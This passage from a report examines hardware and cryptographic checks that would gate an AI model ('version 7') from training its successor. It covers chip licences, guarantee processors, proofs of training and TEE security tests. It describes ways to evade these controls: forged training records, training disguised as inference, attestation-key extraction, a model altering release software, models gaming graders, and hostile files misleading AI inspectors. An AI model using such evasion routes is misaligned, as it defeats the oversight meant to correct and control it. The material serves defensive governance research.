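Petrie and Aarne describe an extension in which a regulator could renew licences only after auditors receive evidence, from software in a TEE, that the chips' earlier work followed the rules. In the example, the company would get a one-day licence, train version 8 and submit the signed record of what ran. If the record showed unapproved tasks, the chips would get no licence for the next day. This would probably be the quickest way to build something like the gate, but it would detect a bad run only after the run had finished. The check at commit would still be needed to keep version 8 out of use. In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version of the necessary protection did not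 yet work across several servers, and a run on 1,000 chips needs many servers.

### Licence blocks inside the chip

If a chip relies on a single firmware check, an attacker has to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, and stops when its allowance reaches zero.

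Each block generates its own random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a licence signed for that number only, and the block then adds to its allowance. The allowance falls with every operation and returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie made chips stop by default because no regulator can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location.

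A block would need about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks store only a public key, built into the wiring, so the chip holds no secret to steal. The random numbers are 128 bits long, and after 36 trillion licences the chance that a new number matches an old one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Ansari doubts the size estimate, because protection against electrical interference and against leaks through timing or power use would take up more of each block than Petrie allows for.

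The number of licences is another practical difficulty. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, renewing the licences once for the 1,000 chips in the example would require 10 million signatures, which no committee could approve individually. People would have to sign one token for the run, and a server would issue the block licences under it.

*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates approval from enforcement. People or institutions take part in a slow process that produces a signed licence with a budget and a time window. The chip then meters its own use against that budget offline, and a fixed hardware limit caps what any licence can allow. The design is for AI agents already in use, so the meter counts the computing they do when they run, but the same arrangement would suit training.

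The blocks count operations but, like the firmware, don't identify the run those operations belong to. They could limit the company to 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but the company could use all of it on unapproved tasks.

### A separate guarantee processor

The flexHEG design, in which a second chip called the guarantee processor monitors the AI chip, comes closest to checking every field of the token. Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. The guarantee processor could hash files as they arrive, count FLOP and stop the flow of data when the budget runs out. The interlock might be a modified network card, in which case designers would not need to understand or trust the inside of each new AI chip.

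The interlock could also enforce the chip list. Before a run begins, each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority to send data to the other chips in the run. The authority replies with an approval and those chips' public keys. The processors then encrypt everything they send, so a chip that isn't on the list can't read the data or usefully join the run. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to its neighbours would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power.

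Confirming that the chips are doing the approved training is much harder. Petrie and Aarne would have the developer declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the answers. The developer can't always list the operations in advance, because in some models the input determines which parts are used. At the estimated 10 kilobytes per second per chip, the example would produce about 860 gigabytes of logs in a day, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second. The processors would therefore have to summarise the log as they went. Petrie and Aarne call this logging the most valuable thing to develop and say that it still needs significant research. The prototype they mention measures the chip's power use, which is a much simpler signal.

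Ansari points out that one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but that it creates a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much a chip slows down when all its data passes through a second processor. The cheapest alternative would be to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but these are also the easiest to fool, because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for checks between countries.

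Most of these designs assume that the cheat is a person or a company. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises earlier proposals for this and argues that the controls should sit below anything the AI model can reach. This matters for the gate because version 7, as an agent with access to the company's systems, might be able to change the release software but could not rewire a chip. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, also called for off-switches in the hardware and described AI models as "really devious", according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*.

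### Approval by several key-holders

If one private key signs every token, anyone who steals it can approve any run. A threshold signature reduces that risk by splitting the signing key into n shares and requiring at least t of the holders to take part, as *FedPoP* (2025) explains. Each participant signs the message with their own share, and software combines the results into one ordinary-looking signature. The chip checks it with a single public key and can't identify which holders took part.

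Suppose five institutions each hold a share and any three can approve a run. A thief would need three shares to forge a token, and three holders would have to refuse or disappear to block one. In general, if t of n holders must approve, it takes n − t + 1 to block. Requiring all five would make forgery much harder but would let any one holder block every run. If each holder were independently out of reach 5% of the time, a request that needed all five would succeed at the first attempt only 77% of the time, compared with about 99.9% for a request that needed three.

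Petrie and Aarne use a simpler method for approving changes to the rules that a guarantee processor enforces. Each party signs separately, and the processor counts valid signatures from different authorised parties until it has enough. This shows who approved each change, and an update can add or remove parties. But the chip has to store every party's public key, which would be awkward for security blocks that have a key in their wiring, so a threshold signature suits those blocks better.

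The designs are less detailed about what happens when a signer never answers. If approval needs only three of five signatures, the other key holders can sign instead. If too few respond, the request can either lapse or go through after a deadline. If it goes through, a developer could get approval by jamming the signers' communications and waiting. Letting it lapse is safer, and the delay is tolerable for self-modification because version 7 can keep working while version 8 waits.

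That is true only if the token controls nothing except training. In the firmware and security-block designs, a chip without a licence stops working entirely, so if the signers stopped responding, version 7 would eventually stop serving customers too. Petrie would issue licences that last for days, to leave time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. The signing keys would also need backups in several places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

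Longer licences give a developer more time to ignore a new rule, up to three months with a three-month licence. Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum level of service that no authority could withdraw, so that the chip would run slowly but never stop. This would reassure countries that fear a remote shutdown. But if somebody found a security hole in that minimum version, the authority could not fix it without the owners' help.

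### How ready the parts are

Ansari's survey grades each mechanism by the most advanced version in the published literature and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist. "Near-term" means that engineers could build it without basic research, "requires R&D" that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build it yet. The ratings that matter most for the gate are these:

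| Part of the gate | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Attestation with commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
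| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |

The last rating probably reflects difficulties with the institutions and the chips rather than the cryptography, since threshold signatures are an established technique.

The usual estimate, from the Washington think tank CNAS's report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, mostly to protect the chips against tampering. Ansari cites the same research for a further 4 years until enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If firms began at the end of 2026, the system would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* would cut the estimate for an ideal version by about a year because of progress since the report, but calls the right adjustment very unclear.

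Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range by a different method. They allowed 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A programme costing $10 million to $100 million might have parts that operators could fit to existing machines ready in 2 to 4 years, if they proved easy to integrate.

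AI coding agents may shorten the design work in these estimates, but they will do less to speed up the replacement of old chips, which depends on how fast companies buy new ones. Petrie and Aarne's figure is for frontier development, and a chip too slow to build a frontier model may still be able to fine-tune one. For small self-modifications, the wait could therefore be longer than any of these estimates.

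## Research on proving what a training run did

A token approves a description of a training run, so somebody has to check that the company carried out the run it described. Researchers call the evidence for this a proof of training. An oversight body could get this evidence by repeating parts of the run, checking a mathematical proof that the company supplies, checking a certificate that the chips sign, or using recorders on the network cables. None of these methods is ready for a frontier training run.

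Cruder measurements, such as power draw, are not enough to prove what a training run did. A power meter might show that version 7's 1,000 chips were busy for 24 hours, but the chips could have been training on other tasks. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies how much hidden computing a meter could reveal, but it has to assume that the declared computation ran.

### Repeating parts of the run

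One method comes from disputes over ownership. In 2021 Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning, a way for a developer to show that it had trained a model itself. As *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes it, the method has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, say every 100 steps, and records the settings, the random seed and the order of the data.
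2. The checker confirms that the starting weights look random.
3. The checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one of each pair and repeats the 100 steps with the recorded data.
4. The checker compares the result with the later checkpoint and accepts the segment if the two are close enough.

"Close enough" means that

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the list of weights in the developer's checkpoint, W′ is the list the checker obtained, and ‖W − W′‖ is the distance between them (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The limit ε allows for small differences between honest repeats. For version 7's run, the second step would change, since training starts from version 7 and the token already contains its hash.

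Later researchers forged records that passed these checks. The method relied on rules of thumb and had no proof of security. Shavit also needed to guard against a better-equipped forger. Proof-of-learning was a defence against a thief who has only the finished model and the training data, and doesn't know the order in which the data was used. A company subject to the gate has the true record of its run and can edit it, and it might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training.

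Shavit proposed tying the record to the snapshots that the chips save at random moments. Each snapshot holds the piece of the model in one chip's memory. The company must later produce a training transcript (the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints) that leads to exactly that piece. A company could cheat by claiming that the piece was only the random starting weights, or by reporting one long run as several short ones. Shavit would therefore require companies to generate every new model's starting weights from a public formula and a short seed, so that a checker can regenerate them.

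The company could also log a hash of its data and settings before the run starts. A forger would then have to write a false transcript that leads to a snapshot nobody has taken yet. But Shavit could not see how to extend this to training on data that appears only during the run, such as version 7's new solutions.

Later work added obstacles to forgery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests accounting for all the company's computing, so that a forgery could use no more than the declared run would have used. It also lists a test that relies on models retaining their most recent training data best. A checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the tasks that the transcript places just before it.

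Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. At a company with 100,000 chips, they would need about 3,000 inspections a year to catch a run of 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 24,000 to catch one of 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. By the same formula, a run the size of the example (3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) would require about 218,000, or more than two per chip, if the company hid it on a few chips for a month. This kind of inspection suits the largest runs, but a self-modification may be far smaller.

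### How many segments to check

Repeating a whole run would double its cost, so the checker repeats only a random sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the checker repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, and the cheat escapes only if all k checks do. With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance of escape is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft on how rival states could check each other's data centres, gives these values:

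| Segments checked | Detection if 1% are false | Detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the size of the run, so sampling repeats only a small share of a long run. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 0.3% of the work. Version 7's run lasts only a day. If each segment covers one minute, the run has 1,440 segments, and 300 checks repeat about a fifth of it. Shorter segments would take less compute to repeat, but the company would have to save checkpoints more often.

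The formula assumes that the company can't predict which segments the checker will pick and can't change its records after it learns the choice. It also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If a check detected only half of them, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of catching a company that falsified 1% of its segments. The sample never includes work that the company leaves out of the record.

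The share f also matters, because a company that wanted to slip in a few harmful tasks might need to falsify only one segment. Checking 300 of the 1,440 segments would find it about one time in five.

### The problem of exact replay

A check can reliably detect false segments only if an honest repeat gives the same answer, and large training runs do not normally repeat bit for bit. This is because chips round their results, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In training, chips may add thousands of partial results in whatever order they arrive. Every step builds on the one before, so the differences can grow.

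The limit ε in proof-of-learning was meant to allow for such differences, but a cheat can also hide changes within it. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a company could pass off changes to its training software as rounding errors. Statistical tests can limit how much it hides this way but can't eliminate it. Cankaya proposes that the company record whatever determines the order of the additions: the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they handled together. A checker could then reproduce the exact answer, and any difference would count as a failure. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion weights, but only for inference, the ordinary use of a trained model.

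For training, the alternative is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the slowdown on eight H100 chips training a model with 7 billion weights. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. However, large runs often split single layers across several chips, and the available ways of fixing the order in that setup cut the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%. The researchers think custom software could avoid most of this loss, but they have not built it.

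In the comments on Cankaya's overview, one reader objected that exact replay has to work for everything at once, including the mathematical libraries, communication between chips, custom code and data handling. Some of that software belongs to vendors who don't publish it, and any update could break the match. The reader expected the burden to fall on honest and dishonest work alike and to push serious work onto unmonitored chips.

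Cankaya replied that, for inference, identical results are already normal under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its inference software fully repeatable. Developers also have a reason of their own to want repeatable results, which make training more stable. The critic agreed about inference but maintained that training is harder. The measurements by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the critic was too pessimistic about the cost, at least for simple arrangements of chips, but they used only eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands.

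Even perfectly repeatable software would not remove all false alarms, because chips occasionally make mistakes without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Version 7's run uses 24,000 chip-hours, so it might contain none or a few, while a frontier run of 10 million chip-hours might contain 100 to 1,000. A cheat could try to disguise changes as these errors. Cankaya's overview calls for an agreed procedure to decide whether a mismatch is a fault or fraud, but does not specify the details. The critic thought this a deeper problem than replay, because frequent false alarms would teach the checkers to ignore real ones.

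### Zero-knowledge proofs

To repeat a segment, a checker needs the company's weights and data, which the company will want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to share them. It is a piece of data that convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the company could prove that it knows a set of weights and a batch of tasks that match given hashes, and that the approved training step turns them into new weights that match another given hash.

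Such proofs exist for AI models, but they take an enormous amount of computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the main results. A system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one answer from a model with 81 million weights, and zkLLM took under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion. VeriLoRA, the closest of these to self-modification, proved one step of training a small add-on to a 13-billion-weight model in about 250 seconds. A frontier run has very many steps, and by an earlier estimate, proving all of them would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

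These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips ran. The proofs work with whole numbers, so engineers first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which rounds differently from an AI chip. That may be acceptable for proving that an answer came from a certain model, but a proof of training should cover the weights the company actually produced.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to reduce the cost by proving only random samples, and to build the chips' own rounding rules into the proof. Their protocol works as follows:

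1. Before the run, the company publishes hashes of the model's design, the starting weights and the dataset. It computes the hashes of the weights and the data as a Merkle tree, in which it hashes items in groups, then hashes the hashes, until one is left. It can later prove that a single item belongs to the dataset without revealing the rest.
2. The auditor picks some items at random. The company performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the published design.
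3. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A separate recorder hashes the traffic between machines, so the company can't invent a run that never took place.
4. The auditor picks steps, and individual numbers within them, at random. The company repeats those steps privately from saved weights and proves that the chosen numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation.
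5. Each proof also carries a running total of the FLOP used. If the total exceeds the declared limit, the company can't produce a valid proof.

The last step would suit the FLOP budget in an approval token. By the formula given earlier, if 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, an auditor who samples 4,605 of them has about a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of missing the error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the auditor needs ten times as many checks for the same confidence.

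Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run the size of the one for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-weight model, would cost about 2% to 10% more, mostly because the chips must add numbers in a fixed order. A mixture of small and large checks would cost a further $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. They expect a proof of concept that developers could deploy within about 36 months, by mid-2029, and special chips that would do the same job in six to ten years.

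The percentages would be higher for a smaller run. At their price of $2 per chip-hour, version 7's run costs about $48,000. If version 7 had 405 billion weights, proving one complete training step would cost about $14,000 and occupy 1,024 chips for seven hours. Checking a single operation costs at most $12, so 300 checks would add at most $3,600, or 7.5% of the run's cost.

All of this is a forecast for a system that nobody has built, and the largest item in the 2% to 10% figure comes from the test on eight chips. The design also leaves thirteen open problems. The most serious concerns backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model using the chips' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a model with only a million weights, and they say they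 would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle there. Another open problem is how to match the bytes recorded from a cable to the numbers inside the model.

The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning, the kind of training in the example, in which a model tries things and trains on its scored attempts. It would cover the initial training of a model on a fixed dataset. To include reinforcement learning, the company would have to commit in advance to the random seeds that version 7 uses when it writes solutions, so that a rerun with those seeds would produce the same solutions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as whether code passes its tests, and version 7's programming tasks meet that condition.

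Faster proofs are available to people who can accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company commits to a record of a whole computation and then opens only a few random entries. This cuts the time for a proof by several orders of magnitude but shows only that the computation was approximately correct. The scheme is for inference, where users want answers at once. Training happens less often, and its proofs can take longer. A slower proof would also be acceptable for a gate that holds version 8 back until the proof arrives.

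### Certificates from the chips

If the approved training program runs inside a TEE, the attestation at the end can serve as a certificate of the run, because the program hashes its inputs as it reads them and hashes version 8 when it finishes. Nobody compares two runs, so rounding differences do not matter, and the company does not have to show its data to anyone.

There are few published figures for the computing overhead of such certificates. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, demonstrates a cryptographic record of the training, tuning and tests of MindEye 2, a brain-imaging model. An outside auditor can check the record without repeating any of these steps. The speaker puts the overhead at 10% of the computing. This is encouraging for small models, but it is weak evidence about runs that span many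 servers.

The weakness is that the certificate depends entirely on the chip. Anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can certify a run that never happened, and Shavit assumed that an owner with unlimited physical access could eventually defeat a chip's attestation. Rival states would also have to trust the few companies that make the chips. According to Cankaya's overview, researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it.

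### Recorders on the cables

Cankaya therefore recommends that rival states give up on building a complex chip that both sides trust. The alternative is to watch the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recorders on every cable that carries information between a group of AI machines and the outside world. Combined with the system overview, the procedure looks like this:

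1. A passive splitter, which is little more than two fused strands of glass, copies the light in each cable to a recorder.
2. The recorder hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. The company sees the same hashes and can confirm that the recorder leaks nothing else.
3. The company keeps the original traffic and writes a list of what each part of it was.
4. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random. The company loads the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own building, which has no connection to the outside.
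5. At least three sets of computers, from different suppliers, repeat the computation. The company trusts one, the inspecting side trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. A short verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

Both sides can inspect a glass splitter, and neither has to trust the other's processors. Since the recorders are add-ons, the system could also work with chips already in use. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

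The company could still try to send information past the recorders, for example in the timing of its messages or in unused parts of their headers. The proposed device includes a gateway that removes such signals. The gateway can't stop a radio transmitter or a signal on the power line, so the overview adds shielding, sensors and guards. The overview leaves open how to find data centres that the inspecting side doesn't know about.

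Recorders work better for ordinary use than for training. A customer's question and the answer both cross the outer cables, and a checker needs only a small amount of data to repeat the computation. Most training traffic stays between the chips. To follow it, the recorders would have to surround the whole cluster or tap its internal links, which carry far more data, so they would probably record only random samples. In the comments, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. Under that plan, the gate's oversight body could examine the tasks and version 8, but not the training run that connects them.

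### Telling approved use from hidden training

The methods above test what a company says it did. A company could also train version 8 without asking for a token, on chips that it claims are serving customers. The number of chips in use won't necessarily reveal this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days, but that a state that controls a data centre can break the work into smaller jobs that look harmless.

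*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) looks for a difference that is harder to disguise. When an approved model answers a question, its weights stay the same, so anyone with those weights can reproduce the answer from the question alone, with little computing. Work is compartmentalized if it divides into small, separate pieces of this kind. An inspector could limit the data entering and leaving each piece and the computing in between, then test random pieces against those limits.

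Training doesn't divide this way, because each step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. To reproduce one step for a model with 405 billion weights, a checker would need the current weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes. A million-word question fills about 6 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass its tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to defeat them. The developer would not have to reveal confidential information.

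A cheaper version would restrict network traffic instead of repeating the computation. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification technology, proposes dividing the data centre into racks of 72 chips. Each rack can exchange at most 125 megabytes per second with the outside, which is ample for questions and answers. A router sends each request to a random rack, so racks can't easily pass work to one another. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long. That figure comes from an analysis by an AI model, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it.

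Both proposals are designed for frontier training, but a self-modification can be much smaller. At 125 megabytes per second, sending all 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 1 hour and 48 minutes. Sending an add-on like those SEAL trains, which is under 1% of that size, would take less than a minute. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design gives weaker guarantees for models no larger than today's.

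Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference even harder to draw, because much of it consists of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses 95% of its computing, under full inspection, to have a model attempt tasks and to score the attempts. The developer secretly uses the other 5% to update the weights. In the example, version 7 could write its solutions on monitored chips, where they would look like ordinary answers to programming questions, and the company could train version 8 elsewhere. Ansari expects that training and inference may become too similar for rules to rely on the difference.

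A chip that could run only one approved model would solve this problem. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, discusses fusing a model's weights into the chip's metal. This is possible in theory, but such chips would not suit developers, who change their models too often.

### A faithful run can produce an unsafe model

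If version 7's run passes every check, the oversight body knows that version 8 came from version 7, the approved code and the approved tasks, but it doesn't know how version 8 will behave. If the tasks contain workarounds for permission checks, version 8 will learn those workarounds even when the run is carried out exactly as approved, and the proof of training will still be valid.

The same is true of the objective. Training reinforces whatever earns points from the grading program. Version 8 might learn to write correct code, or it might learn to recognise the tests and produce the answers they expect. If both habits score equally well on the 50,000 tasks, a proof that the company used that grading program doesn't show which one Version 8 learned. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a related point about the proof at the start of their protocol, which shows that the company followed the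 procedure but not what the model learns.

One reader of Cankaya's overview raised the case of an honest company with a hostile model. If the model pursued its own plans through permitted channels, its traffic would match every hash, because the hashes would record what it did. Random checks deter people who fear getting caught, but a misaligned model might not care about the consequences.

An approving body would therefore need to examine the tasks and the grading program before the run and test version 8 after it. With 50,000 tasks, the first job is too large for people alone. Cankaya's overview suggests AI "inspector agents" that read the material and report a verdict, but such agents raise false alarms, and a hostile file could contain instructions that mislead them.

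Testing version 8 requires access to a model the company wants to keep secret. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure computing services, describes a "clean room" inside a TEE for this purpose. The auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and the test runs inside the TEE. The auditor receives only the results, and both sides get cryptographic evidence of what ran. The oversight body could compare the hash of the tested model with the hash in the closing attestation to check that the company had not submitted a safer model in place of version 8. It would still rely on the security of the TEE.

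No such test can cover every situation, and it could miss a backdoor. The body would need experts who can judge how far to trust a set of results, a standard for what counts as unsafe, and the power to refuse a second token when version 8 falls short. The proof of training would help the experts investigate a failure by identifying the exact tasks version 8 trained on and any other models trained on the same tasks.

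## Security tests of attestation hardware

Most experience with attestation comes from cloud computing. A hospital might rent a machine with a TEE so that the cloud company's staff can't read patient records. The cloud company owns the machine but wants the protection to work, because the hospital would otherwise use another provider. Under the gate, the owner of the chips may be trying to defeat them, and it can open the machines at any time.

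The two uses also protect different things. The hospital wants secrecy, whereas version 7's developer already knows the weights and tasks. The developer would gain much more from the keys that sign attestations, because with enough of them it could certify a run that never happened. The tests that exposed attestation keys therefore have the most serious results for the gate.

### Which attackers the vendors exclude

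Chip vendors try, up to a point, to restrict a machine's owner. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training), Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say that the protection should prevent owners and operators from gaining unauthorised access to a user's data. But they also expect a trustworthy data centre to restrict entry and vet its technicians, and the owner would normally be responsible for both.

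Intel puts attackers with physical access outside the scope of its memory encryption. It says the encryption gives limited secrecy against them and does not stop them from altering data or replaying old data. A RAND report quoted by Ansari found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 also do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

| Possible attacker | In cloud security | Under the gate |
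|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Vendors protect against it | Rarely matters |
| Staff or software with remote control of the machine | Vendors protect against it | The developer's engineers, or version 7 itself |
| Somebody who can open the machine | Intel and AMD exclude it | The developer |
| The chip's manufacturer | Customers have to trust it | Possibly a company in a rival state |

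Ansari also sorts attackers by their resources. Ordinary companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can address in principle. Well-funded groups could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can take apart and alter individual chips, but could not plausibly do this to thousands. The greater danger from a state is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then contain it. A leading AI developer is a company, but it has the money and skilled staff to count as at least a well-funded group.

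### What published tests have found

Outside researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the TEEs of server processors, the general-purpose chips that control the GPUs. Intel has two kinds of TEE. SGX, the older one, protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) and is better suited to training. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

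The most damaging results for the gate came in 2025, when two research teams showed that people with physical access could defeat SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors and obtain attestation keys. Intel replied that such attacks were out of scope and that it did not plan to list them as a vulnerability. One team then extended its work to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, but Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintained the same position. According to SC Media, the later attack also extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, and neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

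SC Media adds that the attack could yield attestation keys that would also undermine Nvidia's protection. Nvidia's protection is linked to the server processor's because, as *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains, Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the processor's TEE. An oversight body that accepted the combined report would be relying on Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia.

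Other findings matter less for the gate. In 2024 a researcher claimed to have extracted SGX's root keys, and Intel (2024) replied that the machines lacked updates and the recommended configuration. Later that year, researchers at the University of Lübeck reported that someone in control of a server's management software could more easily exploit existing flaws in programs under TDX. Intel accepted in *TDXDown* (2024) that one of their two techniques defeated the purpose of a protective feature. In 2026 another group reported that a hostile cloud host could infer private data from machines under TDX, and Intel answered in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers could prevent this by following its guidance. Leaked secrets would harm the hospital, but they would help version 7's developer only if they included a key.

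A long list of flaws doesn't prove that the approach is hopeless. A June 2026 post from MIRI's fellowship programme argues that complex systems inevitably have bugs and that years of testing can build confidence in them. Intel says that an extra protection on its newer processors helps against one of the two attacks on SGX. But the post also argues that vendors gain little from protecting their products against extreme adversaries, since cloud customers can rely on guards and locked cages instead.

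Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on, and says that owners can use certificates to prove which machines are theirs. A hospital could then choose machines in a well-guarded building. But an oversight body would learn only that the chips were in the developer's building, where the developer can open them.

### The cost of protection and the limit on GPUs

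Nvidia's TEE can now protect a job that uses more than one GPU. Several older papers say it cannot, and Ansari repeated this outdated claim in April 2026. On H100 and H200 machines, one mode covers eight GPUs and the four switches between them, but leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists support on Rubin, a later generation of chips.

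With eight GPUs per machine, version 7's run would need 125 machines. Each could attest to its own hardware and software, but the oversight body would also need evidence that all 125 were working on the same approved run and exchanging data only with one another. Attesting each machine separately doesn't provide that evidence, so the gate would need something like the encrypted chip list in Petrie and Aarne's design.

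Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slowed one machine with eight GPUs. They ran each job with the protection on and off and kept everything else the same. Ordinary use of a model was about 1% to 3% slower when they had configured the software well. Training was usually 10% to 13% slower. For a model with 41 billion weights, each training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, and the whole delay came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchanged. With a lower-precision number format, the slowdown rose to 24%.

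With the usual training slowdown, version 7's run would take about two and a half to three hours longer than the original 24 hours. The delay could be much longer because Asad and Grunseid tested only a single machine. With the protection on, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card. The data must pass through the processors of both machines, over an encrypted path that carried only about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A standard called TDISP would allow direct encrypted transfers, but it needs hardware and drivers that were not yet available for the tested system.

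The two researchers work for Confidential.ai and assumed the system was secure. Nvidia's tests cover only ordinary use. Nvidia's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but the detailed results range from 92.5% to 99%.

The protection also disables some GPU timing and tracing tools because detailed measurements can leak secrets, but the gate needs a meter. MIRI's post notes that researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs through performance counters, which are the cheapest proposed meter. Designers would have to find measurements that reveal the size of a run without exposing its data.

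### Checking the software and the chip

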